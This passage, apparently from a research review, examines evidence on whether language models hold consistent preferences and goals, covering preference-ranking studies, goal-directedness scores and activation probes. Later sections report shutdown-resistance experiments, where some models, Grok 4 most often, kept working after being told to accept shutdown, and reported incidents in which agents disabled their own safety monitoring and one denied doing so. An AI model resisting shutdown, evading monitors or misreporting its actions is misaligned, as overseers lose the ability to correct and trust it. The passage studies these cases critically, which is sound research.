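Newer studies disagree about whether consistency rises with capability. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, each better than the one below. They kept 100 ladders and compared each statement on them with 30 unrelated statements. A model with consistent values should choose each statement on a ladder at least as often as the one below it. Rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail this test because the fifth is slightly lower than the fourth.

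On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed, and the rate for individual models ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models could identify the better rungs, as they ordered two rungs of the same ladder correctly 97.3 per cent of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning turned off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent from smallest to largest.

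The test counts a single small dip as a failure even if the overall trend is clear, as it usually was. But a model that did not respond to the improvements at all would pass, because its rates would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its apparent consistency may be insensitivity to the improvements.

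Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. The tasks included answering questions from Quora and doing work from 44 occupations. More capable models produced fewer cycles and stronger preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

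Both studies may be right, because a model can rank very different tasks without cycles and still respond erratically to small improvements in one outcome. Wang and colleagues say that their design reveals preferences because the model has to do the work it picks. This improves on hypothetical questions, but it gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if the work makes some difference to it, which is part of what is in dispute. The choices are still good evidence that the model tends to pick certain tasks, which is how Wang and colleagues define preference.

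### Whether the rankings predict anything else

A consistent ranking would matter more for safety if it predicted what a model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This result supports predictions only about closely related behaviour, since the model is still stating a preference.

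In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the choices of seven models to infer how each ranked a set of outcomes, including lives saved in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

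| Entry written with | Share of comparisons it won | Against |
|---|---|---|
| a high-ranked outcome at stake | 51.2% | a low-ranked outcome |
| an instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | no such instruction |
| a harmful outcome at stake | 40.5% | no outcome |

The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. If the models' own rankings had affected their work half as much as the instruction did, the figure would have been about 63 per cent. The claim that any such effect is small therefore passes a fairly severe test. The instruction served as a control, like Hertz's magnet, because it showed that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The harmful outcomes showed that the models did not simply ignore what was at stake.

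A model might still have preferences but treat the sponsor as fictional. Its preferences might also affect what it chooses and recommends but not how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama's team that found this pattern. The models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. The rankings therefore seem to predict behaviour that resembles the original choices, with little evidence that they predict much else.

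### Goals that the user supplies

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown goals by giving the system a goal and measuring how fully it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

A system that does its best scores 1 even if its best is poor, and one that acts at random scores 0. The score separates motivation from ability, whereas someone watching a chess program lose can't tell whether it is weak or isn't trying to win.

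In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10 per cent. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, which showed how accurate it could be, and then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. The actual towers are then 1.5 cm taller than random ones and the simulated towers 2 cm taller, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

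Most of the eight models scored below 1. All took fewer measurements when the estimate was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The method assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks used to measure its ability. It also measures only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues note, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal, such as giving short answers, which its training may have favoured. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents.

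Arghal and colleagues gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, a goal and searched for the model's representation of it. The model had to move one square at a time through a small grid towards a goal square. It did well, and rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, however, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Where two routes were equally short, it took the key in 67 per cent.

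An observer who assumed the model was rational might conclude that it valued keys. The researchers suspect instead that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the same moves are consistent with either a second goal or a bias in how the model pursued the first.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct its picture of the grid. A non-linear probe identified the contents of squares with about 70 to 75 per cent accuracy and roughly located the goal, while a linear probe's accuracy was 39 per cent. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had looked as the probe reconstructed it. This suggests that some of them were mistakes about where things were rather than failures to pursue the goal. The figure is weaker evidence than it may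 seem, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal.

To test whether the model used this information, they replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the places the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer's activations at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the result doesn't locate a goal inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues' evidence for representation has a similar gap. Linear probes predicted a model's utilities from its activations, but that experiment did not test whether the model used what the probes read.

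### Shutdown and monitoring

Two disputed cases show what happens when people infer goals without these precautions. The first, described in the philosophical review *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation. They gave models a series of questions, and partway through, the models learned that asking for the next question would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, and some did.

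One explanation is that the models wanted to keep running. Critics replied that the models had questions to finish, and the instructions did not make clear whether finishing or accepting shutdown came first. When Schlatter's team used a prompt that told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in xAI's Grok 4. The review adds that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

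The figures for GPT-5 and o3 are what the critics would expect. But the models might also have a weak tendency to keep running that a clear order overrides, or they might behave better because the order makes the situation look like a test. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for Grok 4's behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't show that the model had a goal of surviving, because it might have prioritised finishing the questions over everything else. Experimenters could distinguish between these goals by scheduling the shutdown for after the last question. Resistance would then be better explained by a goal of continuing to run, because a model whose only goal was to finish the questions would have no reason to resist.

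Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against inferring motives too quickly from such behaviour. They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. In their view, the earlier researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The shutdown experiments report rates for many models rather than anecdotes. But the claim that a model wants to survive is a weak theory until someone specifies when such a model would behave differently from one whose only goal is to finish its work.

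The second case happened during real work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat application. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off in several other cases.

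OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. That caution seems right. The agent that switched off the alerts may have treated them as messages it was not supposed to send. The other agent's denial may have been a deliberate lie or an inaccurate summary of a long task, since the copied code could have removed the monitor without the agent keeping track of it.

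OpenAI could test these explanations because they predict different behaviour. An agent that takes instructions too literally should disable a harmless notification as readily as a safety alert, whereas one that evades monitoring should disable mainly the safety alert, and more often when it has something to hide. A few incidents can't show either pattern, especially without a count of how often agents could have disabled the monitoring but didn't.

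OpenAI doesn't need to know its agents' goals to conclude that they sometimes disable monitoring and that its systems should prevent this. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider these incidents its most severe. If a model has a 72 per cent chance of continuing to work after it is ordered to accept shutdown, that is a serious fault whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that reads them too literally, but an agent that tries to avoid monitoring might look for a way around them.

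### Which conditions each claim meets

The following judgements apply the five conditions from gravitational physics to the three claims about goals. Like the earlier ones, they are an interpretation.

| Condition | Consistency | Prediction | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests do not presuppose it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Violation parameter with a measurable bound | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Argument from tests to the general claim | Only for the observed choices | No | No |
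| Supporters of rival theories agree on it | Partly | No | No |
| Stated domain | Yes, for one model, format and set of options | Partly | Partly |

Counting the cycles in a model's choices or calculating an efficiency index does not require assuming that the model has a utility function. If the choices pass the consistency test, Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits them, though this covers only the choices in the data. People who disagree about whether models have values can accept this result, although they still disagree about whether a forced choice is a fair question.

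For prediction, the violation parameter is the gap between what the utility function predicts and what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman bounded how much models' rankings affect the quality of the models' writing, and others could do the same for refusals, advice or tool use. Each result would cover only the behaviour tested, because no theory specifies which kinds of behaviour a ranking should govern.

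Researchers who look for a representation of a goal usually have to name the goal first, because they need labels to train a probe. They can then edit the representation they find and measure how much the behaviour changes, but the attempt with GPT-OSS-20B was preliminary and covered one model in one simple environment. More observations of behaviour alone can't identify the goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's maximiser and minimiser would pass every behavioural test equally well.
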